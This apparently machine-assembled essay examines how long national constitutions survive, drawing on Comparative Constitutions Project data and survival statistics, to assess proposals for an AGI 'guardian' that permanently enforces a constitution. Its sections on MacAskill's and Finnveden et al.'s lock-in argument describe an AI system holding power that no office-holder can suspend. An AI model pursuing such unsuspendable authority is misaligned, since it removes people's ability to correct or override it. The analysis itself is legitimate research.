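# How long national constitutions last, and what that implies for permanent enforcement by AI

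## National constitutions and the idea of an AI that enforces one

A national constitution is the basic rules under which a country governs itself. Most states now have a written one, but only half of these documents survive more than nineteen years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a capable enough AI system could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. Whether they are right depends on what usually ends constitutions and how much of it an AI system could prevent.

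### What a constitution does

Among other things, a constitution creates offices, sets out how people come to hold them and divides authority among them. Some texts do this in great detail and others hardly at all. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found that constitutions ranged from 165 words (Bhutan, 1907) to 115,325 (India). Only a third of the constitutions then in force had provisions on how to select legislators.

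A constitution also limits the people who hold those offices, through individual rights, term limits and elections that a government must hold on schedule. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, the three scholars argued that without a commitment to higher law, those in power run the state for their own short-term benefit, and those out of power become more likely to act outside the constitution.

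A constitution also symbolizes the nation. It expresses the principles that its drafters want the country to live by, and a new one often marks a new era. Elkins and colleagues observe that most major political shifts in Latin America bring a new constitution, and the dates of Brazil's constitutions match the milestones of its democratic history almost perfectly.

A constitution's founding settlement is the set of basic rules and bargains it fixes. Either the text or the settlement can outlast the other. Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Pinochet commissioned to give his dictatorship a legal form, stayed in force with significant amendments through the return to democracy, although the original bargain ended. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions between 1844 and the mid-2000s, while its pattern of rule, according to the same scholars, stayed authoritarian. Anyone who proposes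 to enforce a constitution permanently has to say whether they want to preserve the text or the settlement.

### Entrenchment, and who enforces a constitution today

A legislature can change an ordinary law by majority vote. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote or a referendum. Some constitutions go further and contain clauses that nobody may lawfully amend. Entrenchment is a large part of what makes a constitution a country's highest law, though there are exceptions. Israel's parliament passes its Basic Laws by ordinary majority, but scholars still treat them as the country's constitution.

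A constitution is amended when people change it by following its own procedure, and replaced when they adopt a new one without following that procedure. The United States Constitution was a replacement, because its framers ignored both their original instructions and the procedure in the Articles of Confederation, the earlier charter. Entrenchment, such as requiring a two-thirds vote, makes a constitution harder to amend, but a general can throw out the whole document without meeting that requirement.

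A constitution relies on people to stop a general who defies it. Courts are the most visible enforcers, and judges sometimes create that role themselves. The US Supreme Court, for example, reviews laws against the Constitution although the text does not explicitly provide for such review. But courts have no troops, so their rulings depend on officials to carry them out and on soldiers and police to refuse to help anyone who defies them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay on AI and durable institutions, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) point out that many states have fallen because their own military or security forces launched a coup or allowed one they could have stopped.

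Elkins and colleagues model this as a choice by the head of the government. An executive who wants more power than the constitution grants weighs the gain from breaking a limit against the likely harm to herself, much of which depends on whether other officials and citizens would recognise the breach and punish it. If she expects strong resistance, she may keep to the limits, or at least seek an amendment or a favourable interpretation. If she expects little, she can suspend the constitution or commission a new one. War and other emergencies change these expected gains and harms. One of their examples is Indira Gandhi, who suspended elections in India during her emergency rule of 1975–77.

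A constitution is called self-enforcing when the powerful obey it because they expect others to resist a breach together. On a bleaker view, a constitution is only a product of the people's power and has no effect of its own. Ginsburg thinks this may overstate the case, since it doesn't explain why most states write one. A middle position seems right here, in which a written limit gives scattered people a shared standard for recognising a breach but leaves them to decide whether to act. Fear may stop them, or they may no longer think the rule is worth defending.

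### The Comparative Constitutions Project

Much of the evidence on constitutional lifespans comes from the Comparative Constitutions Project. Zachary Elkins, a political scientist, and Tom Ginsburg, a law professor, founded it in 2005 at the University of Illinois. They still direct it, Elkins from the University of Texas and Ginsburg from the University of Chicago. James Melton joined them as a graduate student and became the third author of their main studies.

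The project's foundation is a chronology of constitutional events in independent states since 1789, the year the US Constitution took effect. The Comparative Constitutions Project's own account, *The Constitutional Chronology*, sets out what gets in. A document qualifies if it passes any one of these tests:

- it bears the name "Constitution", "Fundamental Law" or "Basic Law";
- it contains provisions that make it the highest law, either through entrenchment or by limiting future law;
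- it changes the basic pattern of authority by establishing or suspending an executive or a legislature.

Three Saudi royal decrees of 1992 qualify only under the last test. The United Kingdom has no single constitutional text, so the researchers left it out of their 2007 analysis. They now treat a set of important statutes as its constitution. They do not count the constitutions of states or provinces within a federation.

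A separate dataset records what the constitutions contain. According to the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters (2023), two graduate students independently read each document and answered a 650-question survey about it, then Elkins and Ginsburg reviewed the answers and settled disagreements. The latest chronology, version 6.0, came out in April 2026. According to the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*, it runs through 2025 and covers more than 20,600 country-years (one country observed for one year). The researchers are confident that they have found nearly all new constitutions but less sure about amendments, which are harder to trace. Counts of replacements are therefore more reliable than counts of amendments.

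### An AGI-enforced constitution in four steps

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarizes Finnveden and colleagues' argument about permanent enforcement by AI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A ruling power that had AGI and wanted to fix a constitution in place would proceed as follows.

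1. Align an AGI to the text, so that the system understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal. "Aligning" an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had solved this problem, though they suspected that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution.
2. Give the system the power to enforce. It might run the country outright. Alternatively, the builders could design all military and police AIs and robots to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the central system. These machines would also watch for attempts to build armed AIs with other loyalties, and prevent them.
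3. Store copies in several places. What needs copying is the system's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves. No single accident or attack could then destroy it.
4. Reload the original to check its successors. Systems in daily service have to keep learning, and learning might shift their goals. A fresh copy of the original has had no chance to drift, so it can test whether the later systems still adhere to the constitution.

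MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them directly, instead of relying on the Supreme Court as Americans do now. In a shorter version, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive. This is a large addition because it would leave no living person with authority over what the text means, while a court that only consulted the founders could still overrule them.

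An AI guardian is an AI system that has both the goal of enforcing a founding settlement and the power to do so. This excludes a system that only advises judges on constitutional law, which lacks the power, and a robot army that follows any order from the president, which lacks the goal.

The four steps do not depend on what the constitution contains. Finnveden and colleagues give examples of goals that include making future decisions democratically, banning certain weapons of mass destruction and revering a particular religion. They also suggest it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An AI guardian could therefore enforce an amendment procedure as strictly as a term limit, so the rules could still change under permanent enforcement.

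MacAskill first assumes a global hegemon, which could be a single dominant military power (a country or even a company), a dominant coalition of allies, or a world government. He considers it reasonably likely that one will arise in the decades after AGI. Much of his argument depends on this assumption, because a hegemon has no foreign rivals who might overthrow the AI guardian. Without a hegemon, a single country could still install a guardian at home, but the arrangement could last indefinitely only if that country later became the hegemon or kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if they could verify that all military and law-enforcement AIs on both sides were aligned with it. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system.

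Finnveden and colleagues similarly assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution when they make their boldest claim, that it could last for millions of years. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. No hegemon of this kind backed the constitutions in the Comparative Constitutions Project's data, so their record is most relevant to the single-country version and can be applied to the global one only with more caution.

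### What "lock-in" means

People who discuss such arrangements often call the result lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of the long-run future locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and if afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. Human extinction is one of their examples.

They considered a more familiar definition, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, on which lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. They saw a difficulty in having to specify who would make the change and which options they have. For example, if an AI guardian's makers designed it to prefer the constitution as it stands, it is unclear whether a change is impossible for it or merely unwanted. The definition by uncertainty avoids this question, because the change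 is unlikely in either case. They admit that their definition has a drawback, which is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one's current best guess from the settled views of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument.

MacAskill adopts their definition and adds that there is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". A locked-in outcome can also keep changing. If either the United States or China became the global hegemon, its form of government might later change a great deal, but which country won could still shape everything that followed.

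Lock-in is thus different from entrenchment. Drafters can entrench every clause of a constitution and still lock in very little if a coup remains likely within twenty years.

### No AI system holds such a role today

No state is known to have given an AI system formal constitutional duties. The nearest case is Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced an AI system named Diella as a minister in September 2025 to root out corruption in government contracting. WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) described the uproar among members of parliament when Diella's avatar addressed them from a screen. The presidential decrees made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so Diella's legal position was more modest than its title.

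Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the judges did not examine the merits. They found that the provisions were not general rules open to this kind of review, and that the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. But they described Diella as a software platform without legal personality, which helps to process procurement data and is not a member of the cabinet. They added that using a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace a public power. Two judges dissented and wanted a ruling on the merits, arguing that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility.

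The court also set conditions for any use of AI in public administration. The human office-holder must remain responsible. It must also be possible to suspend the system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated or compromised its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). MacAskill's second step would instead require a system that holds power in its own right and that no office-holder can suspend to escape the constitution.

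### The order of a designer's decisions

Nobody has built an AI guardian, so a designer has to reason from the record of constitutions that humans enforced. It makes sense to start by measuring how long constitutions have lasted and how their risk of ending changes as they age, and then to examine why they ended. A designer can learn something different from a constitution that ended in a foreign invasion than from one that its own president discarded or that nearly everyone wanted to replace.

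Once a designer knows why constitutions end, they can ask which of those causes an AI guardian would remove. It might block a coup but be unable to fix a settlement that no longer suits the country. The causes that remain should guide the rules for change, including who may amend the settlement and by what majority. The length of the guardian's mandate comes last because it depends on all the earlier answers. The less confidence the designer has in the rules for change, the stronger the case for a sunset, a date on which the mandate lapses unless people renew it.

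## Counting how long constitutions last

Measuring how long a constitution lasted requires a start date and an end date. The start is fairly easy to date. Elkins and colleagues use the year in which a country promulgates a new constitution, adopts an interim one or brings an old one back into force. About 90% of the documents in their 2007 data qualify as constitutions because they are called "Constitution" or an equivalent name, so awkward cases such as the Saudi decrees are rare. The end is harder to date because a government can stop obeying a constitution years before it repeals the text.

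### When a constitution counts as dead

The researchers define constitutional death as the formal replacement or suspension of a written constitution. The replacement may be a new text, an interim one or an earlier one that the country reinstates. Thailand's 1997 constitution, for example, lasted nine years, until a bloodless coup ended it in September 2006.

On this test, a constitution that the government ignores still counts as alive. Elkins and colleagues accept that this errs on the side of formalism, and they liken such a constitution to a patient on life support. In an earlier draft, from October 2006, they gave a practical reason for the choice. They had no measure of constitutions' practical effect for every country since 1789, which they would have needed to date when a constitution stopped working.

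When the historical record does not show whether a change followed the existing procedure, the researchers classify it as an amendment or a replacement according to what the sources call it.

They date every event to 31 December of its year and count only the last one in any year. A constitution that a country adopted in March and discarded that October is therefore missing from the data. Only a handful are missing, but they were the shortest-lived of all, so the measured lifespans are very slightly too long.

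With these rules, the 2007 draft counts 792 constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006. (A system is one constitution and its later amendments.) Countries had replaced 518 of them and had formally suspended another 82 before eventually replacing those too, so 600 systems, or 76%, had ended. The other 192 were still in force.

### Right-censoring and the survival curve

The 76% figure doesn't measure how quickly constitutions end. Measuring that requires their lifespans, which are not yet known for the 192 constitutions still in force. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. An example with five imaginary constitutions shows why it matters.

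| Constitution | Age when last observed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | dead |
| B | 10 | dead |
| C | 12 | in force |
| D | 20 | dead |
| E | 40 | in force |

One option is to leave out C and E because they are still in force. The other three have a median lifespan of 10 years and a mean of 11.3, but this method ignores the oldest constitution in the group. Another option is to include C and E at their present ages, as if both ended today. The median then rises to 12 years and the mean to 17.2. These figures are still too low, because C and E will both last longer than they have so far.

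The Kaplan-Meier method, which Elkins and colleagues used in 2007, takes into account that C lasted at least 12 years and E at least 40. It goes through the ages at which constitutions ended, from youngest to oldest. At each age, it multiplies the share surviving so far by the share of constitutions still under observation that survived past that age.

1. At age 4, five constitutions are under observation and one dies. Four-fifths survive, so the curve drops to 80%.
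2. At age 10, four are under observation and one dies. The curve drops to three-quarters of 80%, which is 60%.
3. At age 12, C leaves the calculation alive. The curve stays at 60%, but C no longer counts among those at risk.
4. At age 20, only D and E are left and D dies. The curve drops to half of 60%, which is 30%.

The result is a survival curve, which shows the estimated share of constitutions still in force at each age. The median is the age at which that share first falls to 50% or less, which here is 20 years. The same five constitutions have now given medians of 10, 12 and 20 years.

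The method assumes that C, from age 12 onwards, has the same risk of ending as the other constitutions that reached that age. This is doubtful if recent constitutions are more fragile than earlier ones, because most of the young constitutions in the data are recent. They might then end sooner than the curve suggests.

### Why published figures range from eight years to nineteen

The 2006 draft reports a mean lifespan of 14.9 years and a median of 8, from 736 constitutions. These figures appear not to correct for constitutions still in force. Half of the constitutional events in that dataset happened after 1961 and a quarter after 1981. A constitution adopted after 1981 could have been at most 24 years old when the data ended in 2005, however long it went on to last, so a median that ignores this will be too low.

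The average lifespan rose slightly as more constitutions were counted. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *U. of I. scholars collecting, analyzing constitutions from around world* gives an average of 16 years for some 760 constitutions, and the 2007 draft gives 17 years for 792. On the draft's survival curve, half of all constitutions have ended by age 18. About 7% last less than two years.

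The 2007 mean (17 years) is lower than the median (18), which is odd because a few very long-lived constitutions should pull the mean well above the median. If the risk of ending were the same at every age, a median of 18 would imply a mean of about 26. The most likely explanation is that the mean counts constitutions still in force at their current age, like the second option in the example. Multiplying 17 years by 792 constitutions gives about 13,500 years, close to the 12,454 country-years in the researchers' main statistical model. The 17 is therefore best read as the average time observed so far, and the survival curve is a better source for life expectancy.

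The draft also gives inconsistent figures for the share of constitutions that last fifty years, with 19% in one paragraph and 25% in the next. It offers no way to choose between them, so it seems safest to say that roughly a fifth to a quarter last that long.

The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, describes the 2009 book by Elkins and two colleagues on its website and gives the median as nineteen years. Cambridge University Press, which published the book, has almost the same description on its website but with "nine years" in place of "nineteen", which is almost certainly a misprint. The book's last chapter, which Cambridge put online as *Conclusion* (2012), gives nineteen years as the predicted life expectancy since 1789 and notes that Thomas Jefferson had proposed the same number as an expiry date.

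The nineteen-year figure is a median. The Cline Center's wording makes it clear that half of constitutions have died by that age. Readers can easily mistake the figure for a mean, because "life expectancy" usually refers to one. *Book Review: How old is your constitution?*, an early blog review, treats it as a mean and includes a request for more on the median.

The Comparative Constitutions Project says the latest version of its chronology, 6.0, adds four new constitutions (Tunisia 2022, Gabon 2024, Togo 2024 and Guinea 2025), Syria's suspension and interim charter of 2025, and 74 amendments. The release does not include a new median, but the project's *CCP Data* offers both the chronology and the files behind the 2009 book, so anyone with some statistical training could update the estimate. Until someone publishes that calculation, nineteen years is the figure to use, though it comes from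 data ending in the mid-2000s.

### Regions, periods and two unusual countries

Constitutional lifespans differ widely between regions, which a worldwide median doesn't show. The 2006 draft gives medians and means by region. It makes no visible correction for constitutions still in force, so its figures are more useful for comparing regions than for estimating full lifespans.

| Region | Median lifespan (years) | Mean lifespan (years) |
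|---|---|---|
| Africa | 6 | 9.9 |
| South America | 7 | 12.4 |
| Middle East | 7 | 16.0 |
| North America | 8 | 39.4 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 10 | 10.6 |
| Asia | 11 | 16.7 |
| Western Europe | 15 | 31.5 |
| World | 8 | 14.9 |

A few old constitutions raise the North American mean far above the median. Half of the region's constitutions lasted eight years or less, but the average is almost forty, partly because it includes the United States Constitution, which was then over two centuries old. Africa's low numbers partly reflect late independence. Half of its constitutional events came after 1979, so many of its constitutions were still young when the data ended.

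The 2007 draft gives similar mean lifespans, with 32 years for Western Europe, 19 for Asia, 12.4 for Latin America and 10.2 for Africa. In Latin America and Africa, 15% of constitutions ended in their first year. Elkins and colleagues estimate that an average citizen outside North America and Western Europe can expect to see six or seven constitutions in her lifetime.

Constitutions have also become shorter-lived. The typical lifespan was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since. The 2006 draft calls these numbers medians and the 2007 draft calls them averages, so it is unclear exactly what they measure, but both show a decline. Constitutions adopted after 1945 ran a higher risk of ending than those adopted before 1919, even after controlling for factors such as wars, coups, wealth and ethnic diversity, so the decline does not seem to be only a result of more recent constitutions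 coming from unstable regions. Nineteen years is therefore probably a generous starting estimate for a settlement planned today.

The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions and Haiti 24. Together, these two countries on the island of Hispaniola account for 53 of the 792, or about 7%. (The 2006 draft put the island's share at almost a tenth and each country's average at one constitution every three years or so. With 29 since 1844, the Dominican average is closer to one every five and a half years.) The blog reviewer suspected that the world's average constitutional lifespan would be at least a bit higher without these two countries.

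A rough calculation supports this, though the difference is small. The two countries account for 53 constitutions and about 360 of the 13,500 years observed. Without them, the mean rises from 17 years to a little under 18. If all 53 had ended in less than eighteen years, an assumption that exaggerates their effect, removing them would lower the share that ended by that age from 50% to about 46% and raise the median to around 20 years.

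Hispaniola is an extreme case of a general problem. The statistics count constitutions, so countries that write many of them get more weight. If, over 200 years, one country keeps a single constitution and another with the same population writes a new one every ten years, their 21 constitutions have a mean lifespan of 19 years and a median of 10, although half of the people live under a constitution that lasts two centuries. A proposal for an AI guardian in a particular country should therefore start from the history of that country and its region, and use the world median only as a check.

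### Text, regime and practice

The date a constitution ended depends on what happened to its text. A constitution can be amended heavily without ending, and its replacement can keep much of its content. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features, using a correlation where 1 would mean a perfect match. Replacement constitutions correlated with their predecessors at 0.53, while the versions before and after a year with amendments correlated at 0.98.

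Most replacements are thus major revisions that still keep a good part of what came before, and most amendments are small, though they can add up. If each year with amendments left a constitution with a correlation of 0.98 to its previous version, and the changes compounded, about thirty such years would alter it as much as one typical replacement. This is only a rough guide, since later amendments often return to clauses that earlier ones changed. Still, a constitution can remain officially in force with little of its original content left.

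Each of South Korea's six republics brought a complete overhaul of the constitution, and each time the country used the amendment procedure of the previous text. Under the researchers' procedural rule, these overhauls count as amendments. In 1990, by contrast, Afghanistan made minor changes and called the result a new constitution.

The constitution and the political regime can also change separately. Elkins and colleagues track regimes with Polity, a dataset that scores how democratic each country is each year, and count a move of at least three points as a transition. About half of transitions towards democracy, and about a third of those towards authoritarian rule, have a new constitution within three years. Only about half of new constitutions come within three years of any transition. Like Chile, Colombia kept its constitution through a change of regime, and it did so several times.

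Even when a regime and its constitution both change, the two changes may be years apart. New constitutions more often follow a political shift than precede it. In the 2006 data, the probability of a new constitution was 0.29 in the three years after a large democratic shift and 0.20 in the three years before. For large authoritarian shifts, the figures were 0.25 and 0.13. Pinochet seized power in Chile in 1973, but his constitution came into force seven years later. The formal end of a settlement can therefore come well after the event that destroyed it.

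The count includes years when a constitution did not match how the country was governed. Mexico's 1917 constitution was among the most progressive of its time, yet according to the 2007 draft it did not match the country's real politics until the 1940s. Political competition arrived only with amendments in the 1990s. Its rule that a president may serve only one term held throughout, which shows that a government can strictly obey one clause while neglecting others.

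The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg use the term "sham constitutions" for texts that promise rights the government does not respect. Researchers can now measure this gap better than they could in 2007. *The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023) combines data on what constitutions require with data on what governments do. Its indicators cover property rights and the rule of law, political rights, civil rights and basic human rights. A measure like this could in principle show when a government stopped following a constitution, which the chronology of texts does not record.

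A designer who wants an AI guardian to preserve the settlement and not just the text therefore has to say whether that means the regime or the practice. If the guardian only had to preserve the text, Chile's 1980 constitution would count as a success, and so would a constitution that nobody obeys. A guardian of the regime would have resisted Chile's return to democracy, even though the constitution survived it, and might have accepted most of the Dominican Republic's new constitutions, which left the same kind of rule in place. A guardian of practice would have to make the government follow the rules from the first day, which in Mexico would have meant forcing political competition on the country decades before it arrived.

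In the proposal that MacAskill summarizes, an AI system would enforce what the constitution requires in practice. Lifespan data measure how long texts survive, so they are an imperfect guide to how long such an arrangement would last. They can understate how long a political settlement lasted, because some settlements continued under a new text, or overstate it, because others collapsed while the text stayed in force.

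Strict enforcement might also remove one reason that constitutions have survived, which is that a ruler who can ignore an inconvenient clause has less reason to abolish the whole document. Nobody has measured how many constitutions have lasted longer because of this. If many have, an AI guardian that enforced every clause of a settlement would face more pressure to replace it than the historical record suggests, at least until changes made under the settlement's own rules relieved that pressure.

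### What a nineteen-year median implies over centuries

The hazard rate is the chance that a constitution dies in a given year, if it has lived until then. The simplest assumption is that it is the same at every age. If the hazard rate is *h*, the share of constitutions still alive after *t* years is then e^(−*ht*). Half are alive at nineteen years, so

*h* = ln 2 / 19 = 0.0365,

or 3.65% a year. At this rate 16% of constitutions reach fifty and 2.6% reach one hundred. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in seven quadrillion.

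Suppose a designer wants a settlement to have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The required hazard rate is −ln 0.9 / 1,000, which is about 0.0105% a year, or one chance in 9,500. That is about 1/350 of 3.65%. A settlement with that hazard rate would have a median life of about 6,600 years, which is longer than recorded history.

Shorter horizons or lower odds require smaller reductions. A 90% chance of lasting 100 years requires a hazard about 35 times lower than the historical one, and an even chance of lasting 1,000 years requires one about 53 times lower. If the right median for modern constitutions is 12 years, the starting hazard is 5.8% a year, and a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a hazard about 550 times lower instead of 350.

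By the same numbers, an AI guardian would have to remove about 99.7% of the yearly risk to give a constitution a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Removing 90% of the risk would raise the median life from 19 years to 190, but the chance of reaching 1,000 years would be only 2.6%. Removing 99% would raise that chance to 69%. A cause that accounts for one death in a hundred hardly matters to someone who studies ordinary constitutions, but over 1,000 years it would be enough by itself to keep the chance of survival below 90%.

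### How the risk changes with age

The hazard for real constitutions is not constant, and there are reasons to expect it to rise or fall as they age. A constitution may become outdated as society changes, making leaders more likely to want to get rid of it. It may also gain respect and become part of the country's habits, making it harder to remove. Elkins and colleagues did not try to predict which effect would be stronger.

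Their three published estimates show different patterns of risk by age. In the 2006 draft, the risk is highest when constitutions are in their early forties and again at about 140, although very few have lasted that long. The 2007 draft covers only the first fifty years, and the risk peaks near ages ten and thirty-five. It stays fairly high for most of that time, and constitutions seem to become more secure only as they approach fifty. The 2009 book has a single peak. In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a blog post that quotes the book, Elkins puts that peak at age fifteen, with about 27 deaths a year per 1,000 constitutions. The rate falls to about 20 by age fifty.

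The humps move so much between versions that it would be unwise to design anything around them, such as a review of the settlement at age ten or thirty-five. The later decline has better support, since the 2007 and 2009 estimates both show it. It also fits the share of constitutions that survive to age fifty, which is 19% or 25% in the 2007 draft. A constant hazard with a nineteen-year median would give only 16%.

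The level of risk reported on I-CONnect seems too low. If the annual risk never rose above 27 per 1,000, at least 60% of constitutions would still be in force after nineteen years, and the median lifespan could not be lower than about 26 years. The main model in the 2007 draft covers 571 replacements in 12,454 country-years, or about 46 per 1,000. The lower figures may come from smoothing or from an adjustment for other factors, but the blog post does not explain the difference, so they are more useful for showing how the risk changes with a constitution's age than how high it is.

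A falling hazard improves a settlement's chance of lasting a century, but that chance remains low. If the most favourable hazard, 20 per 1,000 a year, applied to every year after age fifty, about 37% of the constitutions that reach fifty would reach one hundred. That is 7 to 9% of all constitutions, compared with 2.6% under the constant hazard. A 90% chance of lasting another 1,000 years would require a hazard about 190 times lower than 20 per 1,000. Too few constitutions survive beyond fifty for a reliable estimate, and even very old ones can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

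The hazard could also fall with age even if no single constitution becomes safer. Suppose half of a group of constitutions have a constant hazard of 8% a year and the other half a constant 1%. The average hazard starts at 4.5%. Most of the high-hazard constitutions fail early, so by age fifty nearly all the survivors are from the low-hazard half and the average is about 1.2%. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that constitutions grow stronger with time. If real constitutions work like this, an AI guardian that carried a fragile settlement through its first fifty years would need to keep protecting it just as closely, because it would still be fragile.

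## What predicts a long or short life

Some constitutions have a much higher risk of ending than others. To explain why, Elkins and colleagues proposed a theory in their 2007 draft of how a single constitution ends, and tested its predictions on their worldwide data. Several predictions held up, but a few failed, including one about the length of a constitution's text. By the time their book came out in 2009, they had changed the theory to fit that result.

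### The executive's decision

The researchers trace most replacements back to the executive's choice about whether to respect the constitution's limits, which they draw as a tree.

1. An event, such as a war or an economic crisis, may make the limits more costly to respect. The executive may also want more power without any such event.
2. She stays within the limits or breaks them.
3. If she breaks them, she can work inside the constitution or outside it. Inside, she can amend the text or obtain a favourable interpretation. Outside, she can replace the constitution or suspend it.
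4. Whichever she chooses, the people who could enforce the constitution either punish her or acquiesce.

The executive thinks ahead to step 4 before she makes the earlier choices. A simplified version with a little algebra shows what the theory predicts. Suppose that breaking a limit is worth *g* to her, and that changing the constitution lawfully costs her *c* in time and concessions. If she discards the constitution, others punish her with probability *p*, and the punishment costs her *L*. Nobody punishes a lawful change. Her payoffs are then:

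- 0 if she obeys;
- *g* − *c* if she amends or reinterprets;
- *g* − *pL* if she replaces or suspends.

She replaces the constitution only if the expected punishment, *pL*, is smaller than both *g* and *c*. With *g* = 10, *pL* = 6 and *c* = 4, she amends it. If the burden of a lawful change, *c*, is 15 instead of 4, she replaces it. If the expected punishment then rises to 12, she obeys it.

The theory's three predictions follow from this condition. Shocks raise *g*, so more constitutions should end after them. Strong enforcement raises *pL*, so fewer should end. Flexible rules for changing a constitution lower *c*, so an executive determined to break a limit should be more willing to keep the document.

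Flexible rules could also lead an executive to amend a limit that she would otherwise have obeyed, as happens in the last example when *c* falls from 15 to 4. Elkins and colleagues recognise this effect. Easy amendment can therefore prolong the life of a text while making the settlement in it less secure.

The condition also implies that enforcement and flexibility depend on each other. If nobody would resist, the executive may find it easier to replace a constitution than to amend it, no matter how simple the amendment procedure is. The researchers mention this possibility but assume in their model that the two effects are independent.

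They expect a constitution to be enforced more strongly when many people respect and understand it, so they predict that constitutions last longer when the public took part in drafting or approving them. Their example of exclusion is Burma in 2007, where the military government picked the drafters, left out the party that had won 80% of the seats at the last election, and isolated the assembly in a remote place. Brazil in 1987–88 is at the other extreme, because citizens submitted proposals to the convention. The resulting text was unwieldy and very long, but it has already outlasted the typical Latin American constitution.

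### Shocks as causes of death

Wars can lead to new constitutions by discrediting the government that lost or bringing in a foreign power that wants new rules. Paraguay replaced its constitution in 1940 after a war, although nobody had occupied it. Mergers and break-ups have a similar effect, since a state with new borders usually wants a new constitution. Most states that emerged after 1789 wrote a constitution within a year, while those that already existed waited 85 years on average.

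Other shocks come from inside the country. In nineteenth-century Latin America, countries often adopted a new constitution when liberals took power from conservatives or the reverse. The Soviet Union and China adopted new constitutions after new leaders took office. Institutions can also come into conflict, as the legislature and the executive did in France before 1958. Indonesia discarded its federal constitution of 1949 under pressure for a stronger central government.

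A new constitution can also set an example for neighboring countries. Hugo Chávez said Colombia's reform of 1990–91 gave him the idea for Venezuela's 1999 constitution, which then encouraged talk of reform in Ecuador and Bolivia.

The political scientist Peter Russell claimed that no liberal democracy had ever changed its constitution comprehensively except in a cataclysm such as a revolution, a world war or the threat of break-up. Many constitutions did end after a crisis, but we can't judge how much crises matter without knowing how many constitutions survived similar ones. Elkins and colleagues, who were more cautious than Russell, therefore recorded every shock they could measure, whether or not a constitution ended soon after it.

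Some constitutions end without a shock because they no longer suit the country. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. The balance of power between social groups can also shift until a bargain that once satisfied them no longer does. Some shocks are partly symptoms, since a badly designed constitution may make a coup more likely. *Identifying Risks to Constitutional Life* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) compares this to medicine, where knowing that a patient died of heart disease doesn't tell you what made the disease likely.

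### How the statistical model works

The researchers used an event-history model, which estimates how features and events change the risk of an outcome over time. Each observation covers one country in one year and records the constitution's age and features, the country's characteristics, any recent shocks and whether the constitution ended that year. The model handles right-censoring by including all the years so far of constitutions still in force.

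The main result for each variable is a hazard ratio, the factor by which a feature or event multiplies the hazard rate. A ratio of 2 doubles the yearly risk and a ratio of 0.5 halves it, so a ratio below one means a longer life. For a constitution of age *t*, the model is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × *r*₁^*x*₁ × *r*₂^*x*₂ × …

where *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard at that age, each *x* is the value of a variable and each *r* is its hazard ratio. For a yes-or-no variable such as a coup, *x* is 1 or 0. For a variable with many values, *r* is the effect of an increase of one unit.

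The researchers used a Weibull model, in which the baseline hazard can rise with age, fall or stay the same, but cannot rise and then fall. They chose it because falling risk was the main pattern in their data. A Cox model, which does not assume a shape for the baseline, gave about the same hazard ratios, so the choice of model seems to matter little.

Coups, leadership changes, regime shifts and internal conflict count in the year they happen and the two years after. This allows for the delay between an event and a new constitution, though it would still miss a delay as long as Chile's.

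### What the 2007 model found

The full model covers 12,454 country-years in 185 countries, with 571 replacements. The table gives its main hazard ratios, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors in the draft.

| Feature or event | Hazard ratio | 95% range | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 2.21 | 1.7–2.8 | Coup within the last two years or none |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 | 1.1–2.1 | Defeat or none |
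| New constitutions next door | 1.12 | 1.06–1.18 | Each one among immediate neighbours in five years |
| Authoritarian shift | 1.09 | 1.05–1.13 | Each point lost on the Polity scale |
| Ethnic division | 1.96 | 1.3–2.9 | Complete division or none |
| Adoption after 1945 | 1.72 | 1.3–2.3 | Adoption after 1945 or before 1919 |
| Constitutional review | 0.57 | 0.43–0.75 | A court that can review laws or none |
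| Greater length | 0.26 | 0.09–0.75 | Longest text or shortest |
| Easy amendment | 0.05 | about 0.04–0.06 | Easiest procedure or hardest |

(A note under the draft's own table calls these figures odds ratios, while its text calls them hazard ratios. At yearly risks this low, the difference is small.)

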